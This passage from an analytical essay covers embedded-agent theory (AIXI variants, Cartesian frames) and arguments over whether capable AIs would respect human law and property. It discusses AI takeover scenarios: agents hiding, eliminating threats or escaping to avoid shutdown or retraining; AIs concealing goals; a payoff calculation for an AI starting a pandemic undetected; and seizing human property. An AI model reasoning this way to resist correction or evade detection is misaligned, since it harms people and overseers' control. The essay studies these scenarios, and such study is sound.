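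The other agents have a harder time. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations of the world with the box's output, so they can't see threats coming when they most need to. The reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and still observe the world. The knowledge-seeker has to survive to learn, but it also needs to keep encountering things it did not expect.

Survival agents can also become timid. Suppose the agent comes to believe that pressing a certain button erases its code for one cycle before restoring it. Once it thinks this likely enough, it never presses the button again, so it won't find out if the button later becomes harmless or useful.

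Ring and Orseau present most of their claims as "statements" backed by "arguments", and they acknowledge that few of these are proofs. The reinforcement learner matches the survival agent when both already know their environment, but Ring and Orseau only expect that learning agents will come to behave the same way. Their mortal agents are also not fully physical, because the world can edit their code but an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it.

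They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. But behaving as intended doesn't ensure that an agent treats other people well. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent in charge of a café might well bribe a clerk to find out what would happen.

### A model that has to fit inside

An obvious remedy is to put the agent into its own model of the world, but that model can't be complete, because it has to fit inside the agent. A complete model would include a complete model of the agent, which, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, would have to be as big as the agent itself, leaving no room for anything else.

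An agent can manage with an incomplete model, but it loses some guarantees. The usual theory of learning from evidence assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and has a nonzero probability, a condition called realisability. Without realisability, the agent's predictions will still not be much worse than those of its best hypothesis. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1024, the agent loses at most 10 bits of predictive accuracy relative to it over the whole future. But the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth for ever, its probabilities may not match how often things happen, and it may get causes wrong. The known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all require realisability.

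An agent is also limited by how much it can calculate. It could know the exact laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe, which might take little space to store, and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Standard probability theory does not account for this limit, because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns the size problem into a formal limit. It starts with a world that can simulate any computation and in which every small region changes according to its immediate surroundings. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet patterns of cells can carry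 out any calculation a computer can. An agent in such a world is also a pattern, a finite set of cells with some for input, some for output and some for its internal state.

The number of cells in the agent's internal state limits what it can do, so it can never produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. This capacity limit is higher for a bigger agent, but that agent is still finite, while the grid is infinite.

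The same paper proves that an agent whose input cells form its whole boundary with the rest of the grid is equivalent to an ordinary agent in the loop of actions and observations. The familiar diagram of agent and environment can therefore describe an agent made of the same cells as everything else. The error in the dualistic picture is the assumption that the agent could be large enough to hold all of its environment.

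Lewandowski and colleagues draw a further conclusion about learning. They define an agent's interactivity as the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. The complexity of a sequence here is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

An agent that only ever repeats one action scores low on the measure, because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict what it does next. A proof for a version of the measure based on prediction errors shows that an agent trying to maximise it is limited by its finite capacity and does worse if it ever stops learning.

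They tested this on neural networks that observe only their own actions. Deep linear networks kept up their interactivity, and gained a lot from extra layers and a little from extra width. Networks with the more common nonlinear units collapsed into behaviour with no predictable structure. These results are about learning algorithms in an artificial task, and they call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative. The cap on capacity doesn't depend on the experiment or on that link, because it applies to any finite agent.

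A finite agent in a large world has to use summaries. Demski and Garrabrant give tables and chairs as examples, and a permit office is another. No agent running a café could model every clerk in Stockholm down to the neurons, but the short summary "the police send back inaccurate sketches" predicts quite well. Rules and roles let a small agent represent a large society compactly, so a capable agent would probably have a detailed picture of institutions whether or not it respected them.

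### Joint AIXI

People had long assumed that AIXI would fail if someone simply put it inside its own model. Wyeth and Hutter checked this by studying the most direct version of the idea, joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else.

Ordinary AIXI considers programs that take its actions as input and print percepts. Joint AIXI considers programs that take no input and print the whole history, actions included. Writing $a$ for actions and $x$ for percepts, as before, the probability of a history is, up to a constant factor,

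$$\xi(a_1x_1\ldots a_tx_t) \approx \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,a_1x_1\ldots a_tx_t\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and the probability of the next percept, given the history $h$ so far and the action the agent is considering, is

$$\xi(x_t\mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,x_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}.$$

- $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ bits long, that prints actions and percepts in turn on $U$, the universal computer from AIXI's formula. The dots after $x_t$ mean that the program may go on printing.
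- The fraction compares the programs that print this history, this action and this percept with all those that print this history and this action.

Joint AIXI then plans for the greatest expected reward, as AIXI does. The difference is that its own actions have become evidence. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, agents in its position bribe the clerk a tenth of the time and the bribe fails. In the other they do it nine-tenths of the time and it works. AIXI gives the bribe a 50 percent chance of success. Joint AIXI gives it 90 percent, because bribing is mostly what agents do in the world where it works. (This is a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be a sign of.)

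AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its programs can print. The history therefore comes partly from a source outside the list of hypotheses, and the usual proofs of successful learning don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, because there is no useful guarantee about what they will look like.

Their test uses about the simplest environment possible. The agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and its reward equals the button it has just pressed. A person would see the pattern after a few presses, but for at least one sequence of presses, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on it. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about strings of bits in which every second bit copies the one before. For some of these strings, the predictor's confidence in the copied bit keeps falling below a fixed level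 that is itself below 100%.

Those lapses compound. If the predictor gives the correct reward a probability of 0.9 on fifty occasions, it gives all fifty correct rewards together a probability of about half of one percent. Over an endless sequence with endless lapses, that probability goes to zero. It can't go to zero in ordinary AIXI, because the program "copy the last action" is on the list with a fixed weight and never makes a mistake. The bad sequence has to be one that no computer could generate.

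A small change removes this failure. The probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, and Wyeth and Hutter rescale them so that they add up to exactly one:

$$\hat\xi(s\mid h) = \frac{\xi(s\mid h)}{\sum_{s'}\xi(s'\mid h)}$$

Here $s$ is the next symbol and $s'$ runs over all the symbols that could come next. Suppose the original predictor gives 0.60 to the correct reward and 0.03 to the wrong one, and leaves 0.37 unassigned. Rescaling raises the 0.60 to about 0.95. With this correction, joint AIXI's predictions become accurate in every deterministic environment its programs can describe, including the two-button world, whatever actions the adversary picks. So in the bad case, the original predictor gave little probability to the wrong reward, and the unassigned probability represented the possibility that the sequence would stop.

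The positive result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, though Wyeth and Hutter leave this open. They also mention, but do not develop, a variant that turns each candidate history into an environment before mixing them, and scores each only on how well it predicts percepts. Up to a constant factor, this variant gives every history of percepts at least as much probability as both AIXI and joint AIXI do.

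The largest unknown is what joint AIXI would do if it chose its own actions. Its policy might never produce the adversary's sequence, in which case the failure would be real but irrelevant. Nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The common belief that AIXI cannot simply model itself is therefore only partly proved, since the known result is that one version can fail to learn something trivial under actions it may never take.

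### Repairs and what they cost

Joint AIXI cannot predict its own choices, but an agent with a reflective oracle can. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Normally a machine with an oracle can answer questions about weaker machines but not about machines with the same oracle. A reflective oracle does answer questions about machines that consult it, and gives random answers where a definite one would lead to a contradiction.

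A machine could ask the oracle whether the machine is more likely than not to print 1, and then do the opposite. "Yes" would make the machine print 0 and "no" would make it print 1, so an oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine prints 1 half the time, and neither answer contradicts the facts.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this device to build a reflective version of AIXI whose policy is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. This agent can learn to predict itself as it learns to predict anything else, without assuming that an adversary picks its actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to many agents. It constructs a class of strategies that contains every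 computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class, so agents can reason about one another without any of them being too complicated for the rest. In repeated games with known rules, these agents eventually play near-best responses to one another.

Reflective AIXI requires unlimited computing power. A computer can approach a reflective oracle's answers step by step, but it can't tell at any step how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as excellent and perhaps underrated, but call its lack of computational limits a serious flaw. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a faster processor, so the theory explains little about why a real agent would want to improve itself.

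Self-AIXI is a cheaper idea, at least in spirit. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), give the agent two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. It learns about both from experience and chooses by this rule:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a \sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

- $\nu$ is a possible environment, and $w(\nu\mid h)$ is its probability after the history $h$.
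- $\pi$ is a policy the agent might turn out to have, and $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is its probability.
- $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the reward to expect in environment $\nu$ from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards.

AIXI plans all its future actions, while Self-AIXI chooses only its next action and predicts the rest from its past behaviour. This difference would have mattered for Mona, the café agent, which broke its promise to stop emailing officials under its colleagues' names. An agent that plans like AIXI assumes it will keep such a promise if keeping it is best. After breaking the promise once, an agent that predicts its own behaviour could learn to expect that it will do so again.

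Catt and colleagues wanted efficiency more than self-knowledge, since looking up what one usually does takes less work than planning everything afresh. In their small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. They also prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI on average, provided that its own policy is among those it considers and that it satisfies a condition they call "sensible off-policy". They conjecture, but do not prove, that it satisfies this condition. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues show that reflective oracles can supply a class of policies that includes the agent's own, but this again requires unlimited computing power.

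Wyeth thinks the off-policy condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. In his counterexample, which he credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 50 points, arriving is worth 100 and drowning is worth 0. The agent jumps in only if it thinks the chance that it will swim is above 50 percent. If it starts out believing the chance is 40 percent, it stays where it is and never learns that it would have swum.

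AIXI would jump at once because it assumes it will act well later, but the same assumption sends the robot back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent, because an agent that can learn that its future actions may go wrong can also doubt them when they would have been fine. He has tried to prove that a modest amount of self-trust is enough for nearly optimal behaviour, but he marks the proof as broken.

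Orseau and Ring went much further in 2012 with their theory of space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a group of bits in the memory of the computer that runs the universe. It has no protected channel for its actions and no guarantee that it will still exist at the next step. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of being inside the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer who considers reality from outside and picks an agent to place in it. The theory therefore keeps the outside view but gives it to the designer instead of the agent.

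Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) departs from AIXI altogether and offers a formal theory of how an agent can learn about a world that includes the agent. Wyeth says the infra-Bayesian programme looks more promising the more he studies it. He describes its approach as inventing algorithms that provably perform well instead of attaching probabilities to unfinished calculations. But he cautions that a superintelligence might have found better algorithms than the theorists did, so the theory might describe only the systems that people build from it.

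### A machine among other people's machines

None of these repairs gives a theory of an agent that is limited, physical and able to reason well about itself, but developers can build practical systems without one. An agent that records its mistakes, knows which machine it runs on and expects that machine to fail sometimes will do better than one that doesn't, because it can plan for errors and breakdowns. Developers who want reliable agents therefore have reason to build in this self-knowledge, and agents that learn from experience may acquire some of it anyway.

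Such an agent would also understand that its developer can retrain it and that a court can order the developer to do so. Institutions therefore matter to it in a way they cannot matter to AIXI, because a court order could change AIXI's percepts and rewards but not its mind. The agent still might not regard the court's rules as binding. Ring and Orseau suggest that a mortal goal-seeker might find a safe place to use its delusion box by hiding, eliminating threats, or negotiating with the environment. An agent that knows it can be switched off has a reason to do any of the three, and its choice depends on its goals and on how well each is likely to work.

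## The case that a capable agent would work within law and property

People already use contracts, property, courts and treaties to deal with strangers whose aims they don't share, and several writers expect capable AIs to do the same. These writers can accept that money and resources help with almost any goal, but they deny that theft is usually the best way to get them.

### Sharing a law without sharing values

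The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should worry less about whether future robots share human values and more about whether they share a law with humans. He compares this to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly wants cheap goods and protection from theft, so has little reason to study surveys of the locals' values. If robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could retire comfortably on their savings even in a world that robots ran.

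Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster, even if it was neutral about human existence. Hanson answers that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, who looked and talked like them, but that trade, contract, law and treaties now work between people who are very different. He argues that the parties need to speak languages they can translate and know what behaviour to expect from one another. They also need to make commitments and monitor important acts, but they need very little empathy.

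Hanson concedes that richer robots might outbid people for scarce things such as sea views, and that war and theft still happen. He also notes that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn their keep. He thinks people can avoid that fate because modest savings, together with secure property rights, could support many descendants. That depends on those rights staying secure, so he advises that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that the same institutions settle disputes within each group and between them.

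Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, at first doubted that law could restrain agents far more powerful than people, and then worked out how it might. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in any smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit a majority, and everyone they approach risks punishment for joining and has a reason to report the plot. If the plot succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and many of them should expect to be in the next minority to be robbed. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, and the victims' weakness matters less than it might seem, provided there are many powerful agents and none is stronger than the rest combined.

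Grace adds that this could fail if there is an obvious line between humans and robots. Each robot could then expect the others to join in robbing humans, and the robbery need not suggest that any robot will be next. She therefore hopes for a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, which would blur the line.

Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, complains that in many stories about an AI coup, what might be a billion copies of a model act as a single agent, and the norms, laws and practical difficulties that usually stop human coups no longer apply. This is the external-optimiser assumption applied to a whole population of AIs. Barnett nonetheless predicts that AIs and upgraded humans will hold most wealth and power, under a legal system that has changed a great deal, while other humans retire in peace.

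His essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* concerns the period before that, when some AIs have goals of their own but are too weak to take over. Their owners can modify or delete them at any time, so these AIs have good reason to hide their goals, try to escape, or ask for more freedom. Barnett would give them some freedoms, including the right to own property and make contracts, while keeping controls on them. An AI that wants only paperclips could then buy or manufacture them openly. If it has roughly human abilities, theft or fraud would risk imprisonment or deactivation, which would mean fewer paperclips.

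A commenter on the essay replies that the same AI could get even more paperclips by owning property and also breaking laws whenever it could do so undetected. Suppose it would profit from a pandemic and, using the commenter's figure, has a 40 percent chance of being caught if it starts one. If we invent payoffs in which it triples its wealth if it succeeds and loses everything if caught, it ends up with 1.8 times its present wealth on average. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not simply because their values differ. The commenter answers that a bargain with this AI would mean paying it not to release the disease.

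The objection also shows a limit of Grace's argument. Robbing a minority in public sets a precedent that frightens others, but a crime that nobody traces to an AI does not. Granting rights does not solve the separate problem of detecting crimes.

### Trade as a reason not to attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, states the argument mathematically. It considers AIs that have their own goals, can plan strategically, and might win a conflict with humanity but could not be sure of it. Under present law such an AI is property. Its owner will want to replace it with a more useful one, and the AI will want to prevent this. The paper models humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each cell below gives the AIs' payoff first, then the humans'.

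| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans don't attack, AIs get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1000 each when they could have had 3000 each by holding back.

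Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose such a right moves 1500 points from humans to AIs in the case where humans attack and AIs don't. AIs then get 1500 by submitting instead of 1000 by fighting, and humans get 3500 instead of the 3000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. The result is peace on terms that exploit the AIs. But if an unopposed attack is worth 3999 instead of 5000, no transfer works, because AIs need more than 1000 to submit and that would leave humans with less than 3000. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that requires them to give up so much.

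Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A treaty in which each side promises not to destroy the other would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine design. They suppose that each trade gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained from an unopposed attack.

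The paper leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and suggests that including it would generally just mean more trades. This is too optimistic. If $\delta$ is the value of a trade relative to the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 5000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Each trade can therefore lose at most 0.06 percent of its value relative to the last. For players who trade every day, that allows a discount of about 20 percent a year, but for players who trade weekly it allows only about 3 percent. An impatient AI might never find peace worthwhile, however long the trading could continue.

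Even patient players need to trust each other. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, since it would otherwise get nothing. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help by giving millions of people, including judges, police and company managers, a shared expectation of what everyone else will do. They would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, improve themselves or keep their abilities secret, because an AI with such a right could quickly upset the balance the bargain depends on.

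The bargain also requires humans to have something to sell. They could trade resources for a while, but once those had reached whoever valued them most, humans would have only their labour left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that labour could stay valuable even after AIs outperform humans at every task. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use all its computing power on primes.

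This depends on what the AI is short of. An AI that is short of computer chips can gain by hiring people, because people don't need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, which people do need, and it can do the maintenance with less energy than it takes to keep a person alive, it will do better by taking over the power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in that case.

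They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but in both cases each side could go on producing things the other wanted.

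### Owners who do no work

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, drops the assumption that AIs will need human workers. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He argues that even if people live entirely on income from what they own, such as land and shares, AIs would leave that property alone because taking it would make everyone's property less secure, including their own. He also describes a financial motive for AI companies that is missing from Salib and Goldstein's argument. If AIs can keep their wages, a company recovers its training costs only if its AIs want to pay it back, so it has a stronger reason to build AIs that share its aims.

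Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which he values at about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to allow it, and they would win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less as a result, though some Americans also care about Alaskans.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview with Filan, Assadi imagines three kinds of AI that own property and are more capable than humans: weak A models, better B models and excellent C models. Suppose the B and C models propose to take everything from humans because humans no longer do useful work. The A models can see that they too will one day own property but have no useful work to do. A rule that takes property from the useless threatens anyone who expects to become useless, so the A models oppose it.

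Even if the C models are confident that nothing will ever replace them, they still employ and trade with the A models. If seizing human property frightens the A models, they may stop working or demand higher wages, and the C models could lose more from that than they gain from the property.

Assadi uses war communism to illustrate the damage done by mass expropriation. Under this policy, which ran from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. He gave these figures in conversation without a source or a base year, so they are best treated as rough. They also don't separate the policy's effects from those of the world war Russia had just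 fought and the civil war it was still fighting.

The comparison is also weak because the Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, which gave those peasants less reason to grow more. Taking land from people who do no work would harm production only if the agents who do the work took it as a warning.

### Would the line stop at humans?

Filan's main objection is that AIs might cancel property rights only for agents that don't do useful work. Property rights are useful because they let productive agents coordinate and give them a reason to invest, and AIs could keep those benefits without protecting everyone else. The A models' fear of obsolescence answers this objection only if AI progress continues long after humans have stopped working. Filan finds that plausible, though he suggests that AI design might eventually reach its physical limits. Assadi replies that a social change,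 even a change of fashion, could still make an old model useless.

AIs might also avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too, and Filan answers that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, whereas the brain did not evolve to be. If Filan is right, the A models are at less risk of obsolescence than Assadi supposes and have less reason to defend human property.

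Filan then imagines top models doing 60 percent of the work and weaker ones doing 40 percent. The top models could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers, something Americans could not do with Alaska. Assadi replies that computers are easier to destroy than land, so AIs facing expropriation could threaten to wreck their own data centres. Small models may also be best for some repetitive work, in which case top models that destroyed them would just have to build more. Both men accept that it is unclear how well future owners will protect their hardware.

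Another worry is that AIs might coordinate in ways humans can't take part in, just as humans coordinate in ways ants can't. Filan thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every major coordination technique. AIs might, for example, run accurate simulations of a possible business partner before signing a contract. Assadi cites Grace's point that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. If ants understood offers, people might pay them to clean pipes. AIs can talk to humans, and differences in sophistication don't usually prevent trade. Amazon doesn't take the stall of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may never understand Amazon's legal and technical systems.

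The ice-cream seller is a weaker example than it looks, because Amazon operates under a state stronger than itself. His safety shows that unequal parties can trade peacefully when both are subject to a stronger power, but Assadi's argument requires the AIs to provide that protection themselves.

Filan also asks why people kill pigs if the fear of setting a bad example is so powerful, since more capable AIs might one day treat people the same way. Assadi replies that pigs don't observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never considered how future AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. The example still counts somewhat against him, because it shows that agents can ignore a precedent when they regard the victims as a separate category, as the farmer does with the hen in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison.

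Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that future alliances may well mix humans with AIs. He thinks that denying AIs all rights would make the division between humans and AIs the obvious one, because enslaved AIs would share a grievance.

Assadi also says that conquerors seldom take everything, and tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax it instead. But the people in this story survived because they produced something worth taxing, which humans might not do in the future Assadi describes.

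The hardest case for Assadi is Tasmania, where British settlers dispossessed the Aboriginal population in the nineteenth century and killed many of them. The survivors were moved to a penal settlement, where most died, though the Tasmanians have living descendants. Assadi accepts that this may have been a total expropriation that left the settlers better off. In his account, thousands of years of isolation had left the Tasmanians with very little technology, and they had no central authority with which the settlers could negotiate. He expects AIs to behave differently because the gap between humans and AIs will be small at first, and the two will already share a system of property by the time it becomes large.

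The first reason depends on AI progress being gradual. The second assumes that a shared system survives as one side grows much stronger, and American history gives some reason to doubt that. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American nations to adopt modern farming and give up the land they would no longer need. The Cherokees did adopt it, but white settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with them and removed them. Assadi argues that the removal was irrational even on selfish grounds, because other nations then had little reason to trust the United States. But he believes Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just, and by his rough estimate it would have left the Native American nations with about a tenth of their land. His argument therefore offers people much better protection against losing everything than against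 losing most of what they own.

Filan also infers from the Cherokee case that once somebody breaks a property system, others have less reason to respect it. He suggests that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, whether or not doing so would be rational. If there were 200 such AIs and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63 percent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and hopes that AIs would police one another.

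### When seizure pays

A small invented example shows what the argument depends on. An AI owns property worth 100 and could seize human property worth 5. There is a probability $p$ that the seizure breaks the order that protects everyone's property, and if that happens, the AI loses half of its own. On average, the seizure is worth

$$5 - 50p,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 0.10. If the AI thinks there is a one-in-five chance that other agents will panic, it expects to lose 5 points overall and leaves human property alone.

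Now suppose the AI can build a substitute order, perhaps by replacing frightened trading partners with copies of itself, and would lose only 2 points if the old order broke. The seizure is then worth $5 - 2p$, which is at least 3 for any $p$, so the AI should go ahead even if it is certain that it will destroy the existing property system.

An AI that owns very little is in a similar position. With property worth 8, it can lose only 4, so a gain of 5 outweighs the possible loss at any $p$. Property rights begin to restrain an AI only once it has enough property to lose. This is a reason to bring AIs into the system early, while people can still stop them by other means.

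The writers who expect peace mostly give reasons why $p$, or the loss that follows, would be large. In Grace's argument, $p$ is higher because the robots vary widely, so none of them can be sure where the robbery will stop. In Assadi's, it is higher because the A models expect to be next. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the loss is larger because an AI that attacks human workers gives up everything it could have gained from trading with them. $p$ is lower when there is a clear line between humans and AIs, or when nobody discovers the theft.

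Assadi acknowledges that his proposal can't handle a single AI, or a well-coordinated group of them, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs it. In his essay, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly without more chips, at 5 to 10 percent. In the interview, he gives a similar range for extinction or a comparable disaster if people adopt his proposal, and guesses that the risk is about twice as high if they don't. Someone who expects faster progress would put all of these personal estimates higher.

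An AI that reasons in this way obeys the law only out of prudence. It leaves human property alone only while it depends on a social order that includes humans, and a capable agent would have reasons to reduce that dependence.

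## The case that an agent belongs to the society that formed it

In the bargaining arguments, an AI and human society are two parties that may be better off dealing with each other. A third group of writers doubts that they are separate parties. They argue that an AI gets its language, its skills and much of what it can do from human society, so an accurate picture of itself would include people and their institutions. This claim is stronger than the bargaining one because it would give the agent a reason to uphold institutions even when it could safely do without them. It depends on where an agent stops and its surroundings begin, and on whether knowing this would change what the agent has reason to do.

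### Where the agent ends

*The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by Alex Flint, defines optimisation without reference to an optimiser. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A group of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint does qualify, because if someone pulls down a wall at night, they will put it back up in the morning.

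Flint treats the builders, the bricks and the blueprint as one physical system. He uses "duality" for the degree to which such a system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it works on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, since the robot is plainly the part that optimises, and one flipped bit in its memory can stop the whole process. A tree has almost no duality. It grows towards its full size, and may sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down, but no one part of the tree makes the rest grow. Flint gives a similar answer to Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether the liver of a person who works for money is optimising for money. The person would earn nothing without a liver, but Flint thinks that looking for the part that does the optimising makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

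Many institutions are more like the tree. When a clerk in a permit office resigns, the office hires another, and if a flood ruins the forms, somebody reprints them. An AI that worked there would be one more part of a system that handles permits, though it might be an unusual part. Flint also considers how easily a tiny physical change can give a system a new target. Altering a few memory cells will make the robot put the vase somewhere else, while changing the shape of a tree's leaves would take the same genetic change in all of its cells at once. An AI clerk could therefore belong to a tree-like office and still be the part where a small change gives the whole office a new target.

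A reviewer commenting beneath the essay objects that Flint's definition leaves out learning. It covers both agents that can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one they are in and bacteria, which just tend to spread. The reviewer thinks this lumps together dangers that need very different remedies. That seems right, and it limits how much we can learn from the definition about AI in particular. But the objection doesn't bring back the line between agent and world. The reviewer suggests that the whole difficulty of embedded agency may lie in defining learning without assuming such a line.

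### One café, two tables

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, keep the line but let it move. A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

- $A$ is the set of acts open to the agent.
- $E$ is the set of states the environment might be in.
- $W$ is the set of possible worlds, and $a \cdot e$ is the world that results when the agent does $a$ and the environment is in state $e$.

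A frame is easy to write as a table, with a row for each act and a column for each state. Suppose a café's AI can file a permit application or not, its human colleague can sign the application or not, and the office either approves complete applications or refuses everything. That makes eight possible worlds, and the café gets its permit in one of them. If the agent is the AI and the colleague together, the table has four rows:

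| | Office approves | Office refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **AI files, colleague signs** | permit | no permit |
| **AI files, colleague doesn't sign** | no permit | no permit |
| **AI doesn't file, colleague signs** | no permit | no permit |
| **AI doesn't file, colleague doesn't sign** | no permit | no permit |

If the agent is the AI alone, the same eight worlds fill a table with two rows:

| | Signs, approves | Signs, refuses | Doesn't sign, approves | Doesn't sign, refuses |
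|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI files** | permit | no permit | no permit | no permit |
| **AI doesn't file** | no permit | no permit | no permit | no permit |

The colleague's signature has moved from the agent's side to the environment's, though nothing in the café has changed. Garrabrant and colleagues would call the AI in the smaller table a multiplicative subagent of the pair, because the pair's options are all the combinations of its members' options. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. If the AI and its colleague ruled out one of their options, such as bribing the clerk, they would become an additive subagent of the team they were before. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency breaks down into these two steps, in which the larger agent gives up some of its options and its members divide control over the rest. People who found a firm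 do something similar when they rule out certain kinds of business and then divide the work.

Their example is a corporation, which can be described as a single agent, as a set of departments, or as a chief executive, a janitor and a personal assistant. The assistant can be a subagent of both the sales department and the corporation without being a subagent of the finance department. The question "who is the agent here?" then has several correct answers, which fits the view that agent and society can't be cleanly separated. But subagency in this theory concerns only what each member can do. The theory does not yet include probabilities or a full account of utility, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether the members' values match the group's and how much mismatch a group can survive.

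### Agents by description

A Cartesian frame assumes that there is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system counts as an agent also depends on choices the observer makes. They start from a standard account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They then try to show that applying each condition requires a further commitment.

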